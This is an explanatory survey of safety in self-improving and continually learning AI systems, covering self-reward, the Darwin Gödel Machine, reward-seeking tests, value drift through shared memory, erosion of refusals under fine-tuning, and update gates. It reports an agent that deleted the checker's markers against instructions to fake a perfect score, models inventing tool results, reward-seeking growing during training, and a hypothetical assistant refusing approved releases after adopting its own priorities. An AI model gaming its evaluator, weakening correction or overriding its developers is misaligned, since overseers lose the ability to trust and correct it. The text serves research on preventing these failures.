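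A Python script can check a program's output but not whether an essay is good or a day's work was useful, so on open-ended tasks a system may end up judging its own success. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, tried this with a small model, Qwen3.5-2B. After each answer, the model chose a number from 0 to 9, which became the reward for that answer. The reply containing the number was rewarded only for being valid, so the training did not directly favour high scores.

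Zhong ran this 60 times with the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order, and all 60 runs ended somewhat differently. One model claimed to be the Guardian Angel of China, some claimed to have feelings, and others produced strings of hyphenated words. At least one learned to fill its answers with praise of those answers. Zhong calls this a toy project, and a model this small may be unusually unstable. Still, the experiment shows that chance differences can grow large when nothing outside the loop corrects them.

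### A system that edits its own code

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, and a later section compares them with statistical tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a trial. Their system is a coding agent that edits its own tools, instructions and workflow while the weights of the underlying language model stay the same. Each round has four steps:

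1. A fixed rule picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The system did better than a version in which the original agent made all the changes, so part of the gain came from agents that had become better at improving agents.

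In another run, Zhang and colleagues used the system to fix a fault in the language model. When the input was very long, the model sometimes wrote fake tool calls with made-up results, such as a list of passed tests. To detect this, the researchers' code added special markers to the log at every real tool call. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the call was fake and the agent lost points.

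One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two edits. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the checker could no longer detect when the model invented results. A different agent scored 1.67 without cheating, by making the model invent results less often.

Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents and found that cheating was more frequent when the agents could see them. Hiding the functions was not enough, because they relied on a log that the agent's own code produced. An independent evaluator must rely on evidence the learner cannot alter.

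The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the rules for selecting parents or maintaining its archive. Some other systems have fewer fixed parts. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

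### Learning to please the grader

The agent that removed the markers was reward hacking, which means taking actions that score well but that the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward-seeking, in which a model chooses its actions by reasoning about what would score well. A reward-seeker may write honest code because it expects a grader to catch cheating. Its behaviour then looks the same as that of a model that does what its developers intend.

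Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader prefers some feature f, such as double quotation marks in code, and that users or developers prefer the opposite. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. The measure of reward-seeking is

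Δ = logit R₁ − logit R₂, with logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)),

where R₁ is how often f appears when the grader prefers it and R₂ is how often it appears when the other party does. A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers first tried the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it identified the right party each time.

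They then applied it to stages of a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while its preferences between other parties changed little. In one task, the model had to break a promise of honesty to finish its work. An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents stated that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% of the time when they stated that it rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 on the log-odds scale.

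These figures come from unfinished, unreleased versions of one model, and the trend varied between tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it does not overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seekers.

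Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If training covers a hundred kinds of task, only about 1% of it reinforces a habit that helps with a single kind, while all of it can reinforce a habit of working out what the grader will reward. The hypothesis rests on a toy mathematical model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare at first.

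Reinforcement learning that never stops could keep this pressure up indefinitely. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), reward grows at the rate dR/dt = κησ, where σ is the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task and κη is a constant. With κη fitted on a single run, the equation's predictions correlated at 0.79 with actual gains across 318 runs. On a fixed set of tasks, the spread shrinks as the model masters them, and selection weakens. A system like Absolute Zero keeps restoring the spread because it rewards only problems that the solver sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. If the equation also holds for such systems, which nobody has shown, any trait that raises grades could keep spreading.

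Developers can ordinarily end a training run, add safety training and test the result, but a lifelong learner has no final version. Its developers can use an update gate to test each change before it takes effect, but a reward-seeking version would behave well in those tests because the gate is also a grader. The Beam researchers used their predictions to design filters and reward changes that suppressed unwanted habits such as needless formatting. It is less clear whether the same approach works against reward-seeking, since an aligned model and a reward-seeker can earn the same reward.

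### Values that change through reflection

A system might also revise its goals by thinking about them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* bases its argument on "value systematisation", a term from the philosopher and AI researcher Richard Ngo for coming to see old values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. A person might start with ordinary moral rules, conclude that they all serve to increase welfare, and become a utilitarian. The new principle can then override the rules that led to it. The resulting values may be welcome, such as concern for animals, or monstrous.

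The argument has four steps:

1. Reflection is useful. An agent on a long project has to ask whether a subgoal is still worth pursuing.
2. Something leads it to question higher goals too. Two of its values may conflict, or it may face a case where human preferences are unclear. It may also change its view of some basic concept, such as consciousness. Developers may even invite such questions, as Anthropic does in the constitution it wrote for its model Claude.
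3. The agent saves its conclusion. A frozen system would lose it at the end of the session.
4. Other instances read the shared memory and adopt the conclusion.

For example, a coding assistant might face a conflict between following a developer's instructions and protecting the product's users. It decides that protecting users always comes first and writes this in the notes that all the company's assistants share. The next morning, several assistants refuse to release a program that its developers consider safe enough.

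Shared memory could also favour some values over others. The essay cites the AI safety researcher Alex Mallen's argument that an agent that wants long-term influence has more reason to pass its values on to later instances than one that doesn't. Over many rounds, the memory could therefore fill up with the more dangerous values.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. The memory-poisoning experiments in the previous section show that text can persist and spread between memory entries. Observers have also described users sharing prompts that recreate chatbot personas, but in those cases people do the copying. The essay reports no experiment in which an agent arrives at new top-level values through reflection, stores them and passes them on, so that part of the argument remains a prediction.

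One reply is that an agent may reflect only on its strategies, considering how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching, and that developers may train it not to question its instructions. The essay answers that a habit of questioning subgoals could extend to higher goals, but concedes that this is less obvious for the highest ones.

Another reply is that training may fix values firmly enough for them to survive reflection. Some experiments support this. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, with rewards for traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction, improved behaviour across several alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, which also became more resistant to prompts that tried to give it a harmful persona. They got much weaker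 results on other models, perhaps because their synthetic training data was too poor or the newer models had less room to improve. It is also easier to test whether a model resists a hostile prompt than whether it keeps the same values through months of reflection with a memory.

### Keeping the goal out of the learner's reach

In 2011 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied what an ideally rational agent would do if it could rewrite its own program. In their "simpleton gambit", the environment offers the agent maximal reward if it turns itself into a program that always takes the same action. A reinforcement learner accepts, because no other choice would earn it more reward. In a companion paper, they gave agents a "delusion box" that let them alter their own observations. The reinforcement learner used it to give itself high rewards regardless of what was happening outside. These results concern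 idealised agents with unlimited computing power, but the coding agent that removed the markers did something similar on a small scale when it changed the measurement instead of fixing the fault.

The basic protection is to prevent the learner from writing to the reward, the evaluator, the top-level objective, and the logs and test files that the evaluator reads. A later section covers how to enforce this. Zhang and colleagues suggest an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest of the system and halt it.

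In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that the update rule needs protection too. Suppose each update is the sum α × (task reward) + β × (human correction). An agent that can edit this rule could shrink β towards zero. It would still do its job well, so ordinary tests would detect nothing, but corrections would no longer change it. Wang and colleagues propose testing for this by giving the system a batch of corrections and measuring how much it changes. Their argument is mainly theoretical, supported by a small synthetic study.

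*RLAnything* (2026) found that letting the reward model and the training environment adapt along with the learner gave stronger results than keeping them fixed. Zhao and colleagues mention, as a possible next step, letting the model learn how to turn its proposals into valid problems, which the Python environment now does. Developers who want better performance will therefore be tempted to let training change more of the evaluator. Keeping the evaluator out of the learner's reach prevents tampering, but a reward-seeking learner can still learn to produce whatever the evaluator scores highly.

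Developers can also restrict the tasks a system sets itself. Absolute Zero rejects programs that use certain sensitive system packages, and runs each program twice to check that it gives the same result. The Darwin Gödel Machine worked in an isolated environment with strict time limits and could edit only its own code. A coding assistant could practise on copies of a company's projects, with no network access and a fixed computing budget. Such rules limit the damage that practice can do, but not what the system learns from it. For example, Absolute Zero became much better at mathematics even though it wrote only code problems.

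People can review changes to goals before they take effect if the changes are written down. Zhang and colleagues kept every version of their agents, which made it possible to trace how the cheating agent got its score. But no one had to approve edits beforehand, and a reviewer might well have approved this one. Its comment described the change as using a "structured format instead of text markers", which sounds like routine tidying. To catch the problem, a reviewer would have had to know that the evaluator depended on those markers. With shared memory, a company could hold any note that states a goal or priority until someone approves it, and let ordinary facts through.

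If the change is in the weights, there is no such sentence to review, and developers would have to infer the change from behaviour. They could, for instance, use the method of Højmark and colleagues, which requires training two copies of the model on about 20 million tokens each for every comparison. For a product with a release cycle as short as Cursor's, this method is more practical as a periodic audit than as a check on every update.

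## How ordinary use erodes safety training, and how to retain it

A system can become less safe even if nobody attacks it and its goals stay the same. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but later training on harmless material, such as school mathematics, can weaken those refusals. This is a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses some of what it learned earlier as it learns something new.

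### Why harmless training weakens refusals

The same weights contribute to a network's skills and to its safety behaviour, so an update that improves a skill can change its refusals as a side effect. For example, if the coding assistant's vendor trains it on a week of accepted edits, the update could also change which requests it refuses.

1. Before release, safety training adjusted the weights θ until the model refused harmful requests. In other words, it lowered the safety loss, a measure of the model's error on examples of safe behaviour.
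2. The new training computes a gradient g_task, the direction in which the error on the edits rises fastest, and moves the weights a small step the other way: θ ← θ − η g_task, where η sets the size of the step.
3. The same step changes the safety loss by about −η (g_safe · g_task), where g_safe is the gradient of the safety loss. If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their product is negative and the safety loss rises.
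4. Nothing corrects the error, because the week's edits contain no harmful requests to refuse. The next step can push the same way again.

Refusals are also easy to lose because they depend heavily on how an answer begins. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) builds on earlier evidence that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, teaching the model to open with a refusal phrase. If the model then trains on thousands of answers that begin by helping, it may start to answer harmful requests the same way.

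In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues gave the first well-known demonstration that fine-tuning on harmless data can erode safety training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo (trained it further on a small dataset) using a common collection of harmless instructions. The share of harmful requests it answered rose from about 5% to about 32%.

How much of its safety training a model forgets depends on what it learns next. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2 7B safety training and then fine-tuned it on a single harmless task. The model answered 66% of harmful requests after training on school mathematics, 46% after Python programming, and only 6% after classifying film reviews.

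A system that keeps learning goes through many such updates. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) trained models on code completion, German summaries and science questions, in all six possible orders. Averaged over the orders, the share of harmful requests the models answered rose from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama 3 8B and from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral 7B. When Llama trained on science questions first, its rate rose only to 10.4% after that task, but when they came last, its final rate averaged 47.7%.

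Guo and colleagues trained a Llama 2 chat model on medicine, law and code in turn. Its safety score, which averages refusals, truthfulness and freedom from social bias, fell from 91.4 to 78.3, then 61.5, then 43.6, and was 24.9 after two more subjects. The order of the first three subjects made little difference here, perhaps because the tasks and safety measure differed from those in the other study. In both studies the damage built up over several updates, so a test after the first update would have understated it.

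### When a narrow flaw spreads

Training on one kind of bad example can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. On a selected set of questions unrelated to coding, the model then gave harmful replies about 20% of the time, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, so the apparent intent behind the examples seems to matter.

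A coding assistant could encounter flawed data like this in ordinary use, since developers often accept code without noticing a security hole. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how little flawed data is enough to make a model more dishonest. They mixed wrong medical answers into a clean training set and measured how often the model contradicted its own beliefs under pressure. With only 1% wrong answers, this rate was still above its original level, by about 30 percentage points for Qwen3-235B and 24 for Seed-OSS-36B. Fine-tuning itself may account for some of the rise. In a separate experiment, subtle errors often did as much damage as severe ones.

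The report also simulated users whose ratings favoured answers that matched their biases. Models trained on the conversations these users liked became more dishonest than models trained on normal users' favourites. The gap was larger when the models imitated the favoured conversations than when they learned by comparing good and bad ones. A product that learns from accepted and rejected suggestions could become dishonest in the same way without any attacker.

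### Four routes to misevolution

Safety can also erode without changes to the weights. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads to harmful results. They tested four routes to it, one for each part of a learning system described earlier: the model's weights, memory, tools and workflow.

For the weights, they examined systems that write their own training tasks, including versions of Absolute Zero. All of these models scored lower on safety tests after self-training. When the researchers repeated Absolute Zero's training for 200 steps and tested the model every 10 steps, its scores declined gradually. Some of the models were base models, which have had little safety training to lose, but a system built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which had received safety training, declined too. An agent that operates a computer and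 sets itself harder tasks after failures also lost some of its caution. It carried out harmful instructions it had once refused and no longer avoided phishing websites.

The memory tests did not change any model weights. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of ordinary software repairs three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. With those strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too heavily on past experience without checking whether it applies to the new case.

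For a second memory test, they wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a history in which a shortcut had earned good ratings, followed by a request where the shortcut would do harm. One medical agent had learned that reassurance pleases patients, and it advised deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Agents took the unsafe action in 71.8% of cases, averaged over the models tested, and never took it without the memories. Because the researchers wrote the histories by hand, these figures measure how easily a misleading history sways an agent, not how often such a history arises.

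In another experiment, a customer service agent built up its own memory over 100 simulated conversations. Its behaviour stayed stable until about the sixtieth, then suddenly became much worse. Shortly before the decline, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. Decline through memory can therefore be abrupt, unlike the gradual decline seen with self-training.

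To test tool-making, the researchers gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and invited the agent to write a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive. In the second, careless use of that tool could be dangerous, because the archive might contain a file path designed to overwrite system files. The eight models behaved unsafely in 56% to 76% of the second tasks, with an average of 65.5%. Sometimes the tool was flawed, and sometimes the agent left out a check when using a sound tool. There is no "before" figure for comparison. A frozen model could write an equally flawed tool, but learning adds to the danger because the agent saves the tool and reuses it.

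The agents also had to decide whether to adopt outside tools. The researchers hid malicious code in eight popular GitHub projects to make 371 samples. The most cautious of the six models rejected 7.28% of them, and the two least cautious each rejected 0.27%.

The workflow test used AFlow, a program that searches for the sequence of steps with the best coding results. After 20 rounds, it had produced a workflow that generated three answers and combined them in a final step. The final step of this seemingly harmless workflow favored detailed answers. Given a malicious program that really contacted an attacker's server and another that only printed a simulation, it selected the first. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

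Shao and colleagues then tried simple fixes. They gave the self-trained model a short course of safety training, told the agents to treat memories as references, not rules, asked them to assess outside code before adopting it, and added a safety reminder to the final workflow step.

| Route and measure | Before learning | After learning | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: safe answers, Absolute Zero 7B | above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
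| Memory: refusals of harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful coding requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory: unsafe actions after a misleading history | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Tools: malicious projects rejected, Qwen3-235B | not measured | 7.28% | 69.0% |
| Workflow: refusals of harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful coding requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

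The repairs for memory and workflow restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals. The instruction to assess outside code helped far more, but three in ten malicious projects still got through. The researchers also proposed, but did not test, an automatic scan of the tools that agents write themselves and a second check each time an agent reuses one.

In the Shanghai report of February 2026, Liu and colleagues re-examined the memory and tool routes. They concluded that harmful shortcuts and unsafe reuse of tools persist at "non-negligible levels", and that safety reminders in the prompt give only superficial protection. However, agents that rewrote their own configuration while taking part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not seem to become less safe. Erosion was common in these experiments, but not every kind of learning caused it.

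### Limiting what an update can do to the weights

Developers have several ways to train a model on new data while keeping its safety behaviour. The simplest is replay, which mixes safety examples into each update. The training then minimises

L = L_task + λ L_safe,

where λ sets how much weight the safety examples get. In one version, the examples contain written answers, such as a refusal, and the model learns to reproduce them. In another, called Dark Experience Replay, the developer stores the scores z that the tested model gave to each possible next word and trains the new model f_θ to match them. The safety term is then the average of ‖f_θ(x) − z‖² over the stored requests x. The first version teaches the model what someone wrote down, and the second teaches it to keep doing what the tested model did.

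A weight penalty needs no stored examples during the update. Elastic weight consolidation adds the term

(λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i^safe)²,

where θ_i^safe is the value of weight i after safety training and F_i estimates how much that weight matters to safety. Moving a weight by 0.1 costs 0.05λ if F_i is 10 but only 0.0005λ if F_i is 0.1. The new task can therefore use the unimportant weights almost freely. The penalty treats each weight separately, however, and misses changes that are harmful only in combination.

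A divergence cap limits changes in the model's outputs and leaves the weights free to move. It requires that

KL(p_tested ‖ p_new) ≤ ε

on a set of safety-related requests. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and is zero when they are the same. In practice, developers usually add the divergence to the loss, which discourages large changes but does not forbid them. The choice of reference matters too. Guo and colleagues compare each model with the version just before it, so a series of small permitted changes can still add up to a large one. A comparison with the version that was originally tested would count the whole distance.

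Gradient projection changes the direction of each training step. If the task gradient conflicts with the safety gradient, the method removes the conflicting part:

g_new = g_task − [(g_task · g_safe) / ‖g_safe‖²] g_safe.

In a model with only two weights, g_safe might be (3, 4) and g_task might be (2, −4). Their dot product is 3 × 2 + 4 × (−4) = −10, so an ordinary step would harm safety. Since ‖g_safe‖² = 25, the correction adds 10/25 = 0.4 times g_safe to g_task, which gives (2, −4) + 0.4 × (3, 4) = (3.2, −2.4).

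With a step size of 0.01, the ordinary step moves the weights by (−0.02, 0.04). To a first approximation, this lowers the task loss by 0.20 and raises the safety loss by 0.10. The corrected step moves them by (−0.032, 0.024), which leaves the safety loss unchanged and lowers the task loss by 0.16, or 80% of the ordinary step's reduction. The approximation treats the losses as linear, but real losses curve, so small errors can accumulate over thousands of steps. The correction protects only the behaviour that the safety examples cover.

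SafeAnchor extends this from one safety direction to several. It computes gradients on 500 safety examples and finds the directions in which they vary most, about eight per layer on average. It then removes most or all of the task gradient along those directions, removing more in the layers that matter most to safety. After training on each subject, it recalculates the directions and tests the model on 200 harmful requests. If the refusal rate has fallen more than 5% below its original level, it runs a short round of replay.

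Finally, a developer can put the update in a small adapter. The most common kind, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product BA of two much smaller matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, the developer trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. As long as the adapter stays separate, deleting it restores the tested model. But the adapter does little for safety while it is in use. Alssum and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado all trained with LoRA, and their models still lost their refusals.

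### How well these methods work

Alssum and colleagues compared several methods on Llama 2 7B. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model answered after each kind of training, so lower is better. "Matching internal activations" means penalising changes in the last hidden layer's activations on the new data.

| Method | Harmless mathematics | Harmless programming | Mathematics with 10% harmful examples | Mathematics with 30% harmful examples |
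|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0% | 46.4% | 76.7% | 84.8% |
| Weight penalty | 44.8% | 8.7% | – | – |
| Matching internal activations | 2.7% | 4.3% | 2.7% | 59.9% |
| Gradient projection | 0.9% | 0.4% | 16.6% | – |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.8% |

The weight penalty did worst, failing to protect refusals during mathematics training and cutting the model's score on a programming test from 20.7% to 8.5%. Gradient projection worked well on harmless data but less well when the data contained harmful examples, whose gradients directly oppose the safety gradient. Replay worked best and needed little data. With 50 safety examples instead of 250, and 10% harmful examples in the training data, the model answered 3.5% of harmful requests.

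Replay can also make a model refuse too much. In the test with 10% harmful examples, the replay model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% for the unprotected model. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado investigated where this cost comes from by switching the two versions of replay on and off separately. These are their averages over three task orders:

| Training | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless requests refused |
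|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Written answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Tested model's outputs | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Written answers made Mistral much safer, but also made it refuse two thirds of the difficult harmless requests. Matching the tested model's outputs kept the rates of harmful answers and refusals near their starting values. This second method better suits a developer who has already tested and approved a model, since it keeps the behaviour that passed. It also keeps the faults, as Mistral's 46.7% shows. In a smaller test, an even mix of harmful and harmless replay examples reduced the excess refusals by 11 to 15 percentage points, while harmful answers rose by 1 to 6 points.

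Scores on the new tasks barely differed between these versions, so a company that tracks only usefulness would miss both the lost refusals and the excess ones. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also measured a direction in the network's activations that earlier research had linked to refusal, but changes in it did not reliably indicate a loss of safety. On Mistral, the direction rotated about equally far with no replay, which made the model less safe, and with written answers, which made it far safer.

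SafeAnchor raised the safety score after three subjects from 43.6 to 85.2, while the average score on the new subjects dropped by only 1.3 points. The original safety score was 91.4. Most of the gain came from projection, which alone reached 82.4. The safety score still fell by about two points per subject and was 81.6 after five. If it kept falling at that rate, it would be near 52 after twenty. Nobody has tested a series that long, but a small loss per update matters for a product that updates every day.

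Results for plain replay differ between studies. Guo and colleagues mixed 10% safety data into each subject and scored only 64.8, while Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used a similar proportion of written answers and got almost complete refusal of harmful requests. Truthfulness and social bias make up two thirds of the SafeAnchor score, and refusal examples may do little for either. That would explain part of the gap, but the training data and settings also differed.

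*Safe-FCL* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies projection to a different part of the system, a separate detector that judges changes to a shared model. Ten clients, three of them malicious, train copies of the model and send in their changes. The detector has to learn new attack patterns without forgetting old ones, and projection raised its final accuracy from 92.4% to 94.5%. The shared model scored 92.5% on a rule-based safety test, compared with 92.1% for the best alternative and 53.8% for plain averaging. The 0.4-point lead may not hold up if the experiment is repeated, but the result is still a reminder that a learned safety check can itself forget.

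All these experiments used models of about 2 to 9 billion parameters and at most five updates. They support replay and projection over a weight penalty, but they can't show how either method performs on a frontier model after hundreds of updates.

### Updates that leave the released file unchanged

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter kind of limit. Companies often release models in compressed form, storing each weight as one of 16 codes plus a scale shared by a block of weights. Compression rounds the weights, so many slightly different values get the same code. The method lets each weight change only within the interval, or cell, of values that round to its released code.

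Suppose a code represents 0.30 and its neighbours represent 0.20 and 0.42. Every value between the midpoints, 0.25 and 0.36, rounds to 0.30. The nearer edge is 0.05 away, so the method allows the weight to move by slightly less than 0.05 in either direction. For a whole matrix, the formula is

W = Ŵ + M ⊙ tanh(s B Aᵀ),

where Ŵ holds the released weights, M holds the permitted distance for each one, s is a constant, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Training adjusts only the small matrices A and B. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no amount of training should push a weight out of its cell. In practice, one weight in 1.4 billion escaped in each of two long runs.

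The cells have a surprising amount of room. In published compressed models, Liu and colleagues stored 83% to 99% of a collection of real facts this way. An 8-billion-parameter model learned six sets of facts in a row, with replay, and kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned from each earlier set. But each update uses up room. The model's success at learning a new set fell by about half over the series, even though the researchers recompressed it after every second set. Recompressing restores the room, but it changed about a third of the codes, so the researchers treat the result as a new major version.

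The guarantee covers the file but not the model's behaviour, because users interact with a model that runs on W, which differs from the released Ŵ. One failed update stayed entirely within the cells but left the model unable to predict text. The series of six updates lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by 13.7 points. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that matching codes do not mean that a certification of behaviour still holds after an update, and they recommend retesting the updated model.

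If an update removed the model's refusals while staying inside the cells, every code would still match and the file check would pass. Liu and colleagues argue that a new evaluation would expose a hidden change, because learning one collection of facts moved the HellaSwag score by seven points. That may not hold for refusals, since refusal rates in the replay experiments changed by tens of points while task scores hardly moved. An evaluator would have to test refusals directly. The demonstrations of In-Cell Learning concern only factual recall.

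The paper also helps explain the weak results of weight penalties. For a small change δ in the weights, the KL divergence is about ½ δᵀFδ, where the matrix F captures the effects of individual weights and of their interactions. A weight penalty keeps only the diagonal of F, which describes each weight alone. In Liu and colleagues' tests on random changes within the cells, a diagonal estimate understated the true divergence by a factor of 16 to 383. A developer who relied on it to cap drift could therefore allow far more drift than intended.

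### Repeating character training between updates

Developers can also repeat part of the original safety training after each batch of updates, before releasing the new version. Character training aims at general traits, such as honesty and acceptance of correction, so it covers more than a list of forbidden requests. There is some reason to put character training last, because Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cite an experiment by Ung and colleagues in which a model lost more safety when task training came after safety training than when it came before.

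The evidence for such repairs is mixed and mostly concerns refusals. Shao and colleagues gave Absolute Zero a short course of safety training, which recovered only about three percentage points. In SafeAnchor, 200 steps of corrective replay recovered 2.7 points, and doubling the steps added only 0.2. Repeating the training also takes time, which is scarce when updates are released every few hours, and it does not remove a misleading lesson from the system's memory.

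The content of the training may matter more than its frequency. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that some alignment training carries over to very different situations. When they trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AI systems behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

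In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A developer who retrains a model on the same few hundred refusals after every update could therefore keep its refusal score high while its behaviour in other situations gets worse. Broader training material should reduce that risk, and tests can reveal the problem only if they include situations the retraining left out.

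## Deciding which updates to accept

Training methods that protect old behaviour make a bad update less likely, but someone still has to decide whether to adopt the result. An update gate is a test that a proposed update must pass before it is adopted. The gate compares the current version of the system (the incumbent) with a copy that includes the change (the candidate). If the candidate passes, it becomes the new incumbent; otherwise the system discards it and users notice nothing. Cursor, for example, tests each Composer version for regressions before release.

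### Proof before every change

The Gödel machine applies the strictest test to updates, requiring a mathematical proof before it accepts one. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that interacts with the outside world while searching for ways to rewrite its own code. It generates possible rewrites and attempted proofs until it proves that making a rewrite now leads to higher utility than leaving the code alone. The designers supply the formula for utility, such as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. Leaving the code alone includes continuing to search, so the proof also establishes that the rewrite is better than waiting for another one.

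To prove anything, the machine needs axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its rewards and the ways its surroundings may respond. Engineers could in principle write the axioms for hardware and code. But for the coding assistant, they would also need axioms about how developers react to its suggestions, and nobody has a formal model of that. If the axioms allowed for every possible reaction, hardly any change would be provably useful.

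Gödel's incompleteness theorem also imposes a limit that better engineering cannot remove. Any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore some useful rewrites because it cannot prove they are useful, and others because the proofs would take too much time or memory.

A proof also covers only what the utility formula includes. If the formula counted only successful builds, the coding assistant could correctly prove that skipping the security scan is an improvement.

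### Tests with a known error rate

Statistical gates rely on trials and allow a small, stated chance of error. In 2015 Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed high-confidence policy improvement for reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Their method estimates a new policy's performance from records of the old one, without running the new policy first. If the new policy would take a recorded series of actions twice as often as the old one did, that record counts double. The method then calculates a lower bound on the new policy's performance and adopts the policy only if the bound is high enough.

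In 2019 Thomas and colleagues applied the same idea to harmful behaviour. They called their algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The designer defines a measure g of the unwanted behaviour, where g ≤ 0 is acceptable, and sets a permitted chance of error δ. The algorithm then works as follows.

1. It splits the data into two parts.
2. It uses one part to choose a candidate.
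3. It uses the other part to calculate an upper bound on g for that candidate. The bound is correct with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. It returns the candidate if the bound is at most zero. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

Suppose the coding assistant's vendor wants the model to answer fewer than 1% of harmful requests and sets δ at 1%. If a candidate answers none of 500 randomly chosen harmful requests, the upper bound is 0.92% and the candidate passes. If it answers one, the observed rate is only 0.2%, but the bound is about 1.3% and the candidate fails, because the gate rejects any update that hasn't been shown to meet the limit.

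### Repeated tests and the error budget

The guarantee in that example covers one decision, but a lifelong learner makes many. Suppose the gate has a 1% chance of accepting any given harmful change. If it evaluates 100 harmful proposals and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With a five-hour release cycle like Composer's, a product goes through 100 updates in about three weeks. Most of them would presumably be harmless, but an attacker who can keep causing harmful proposals needs only one to be accepted.

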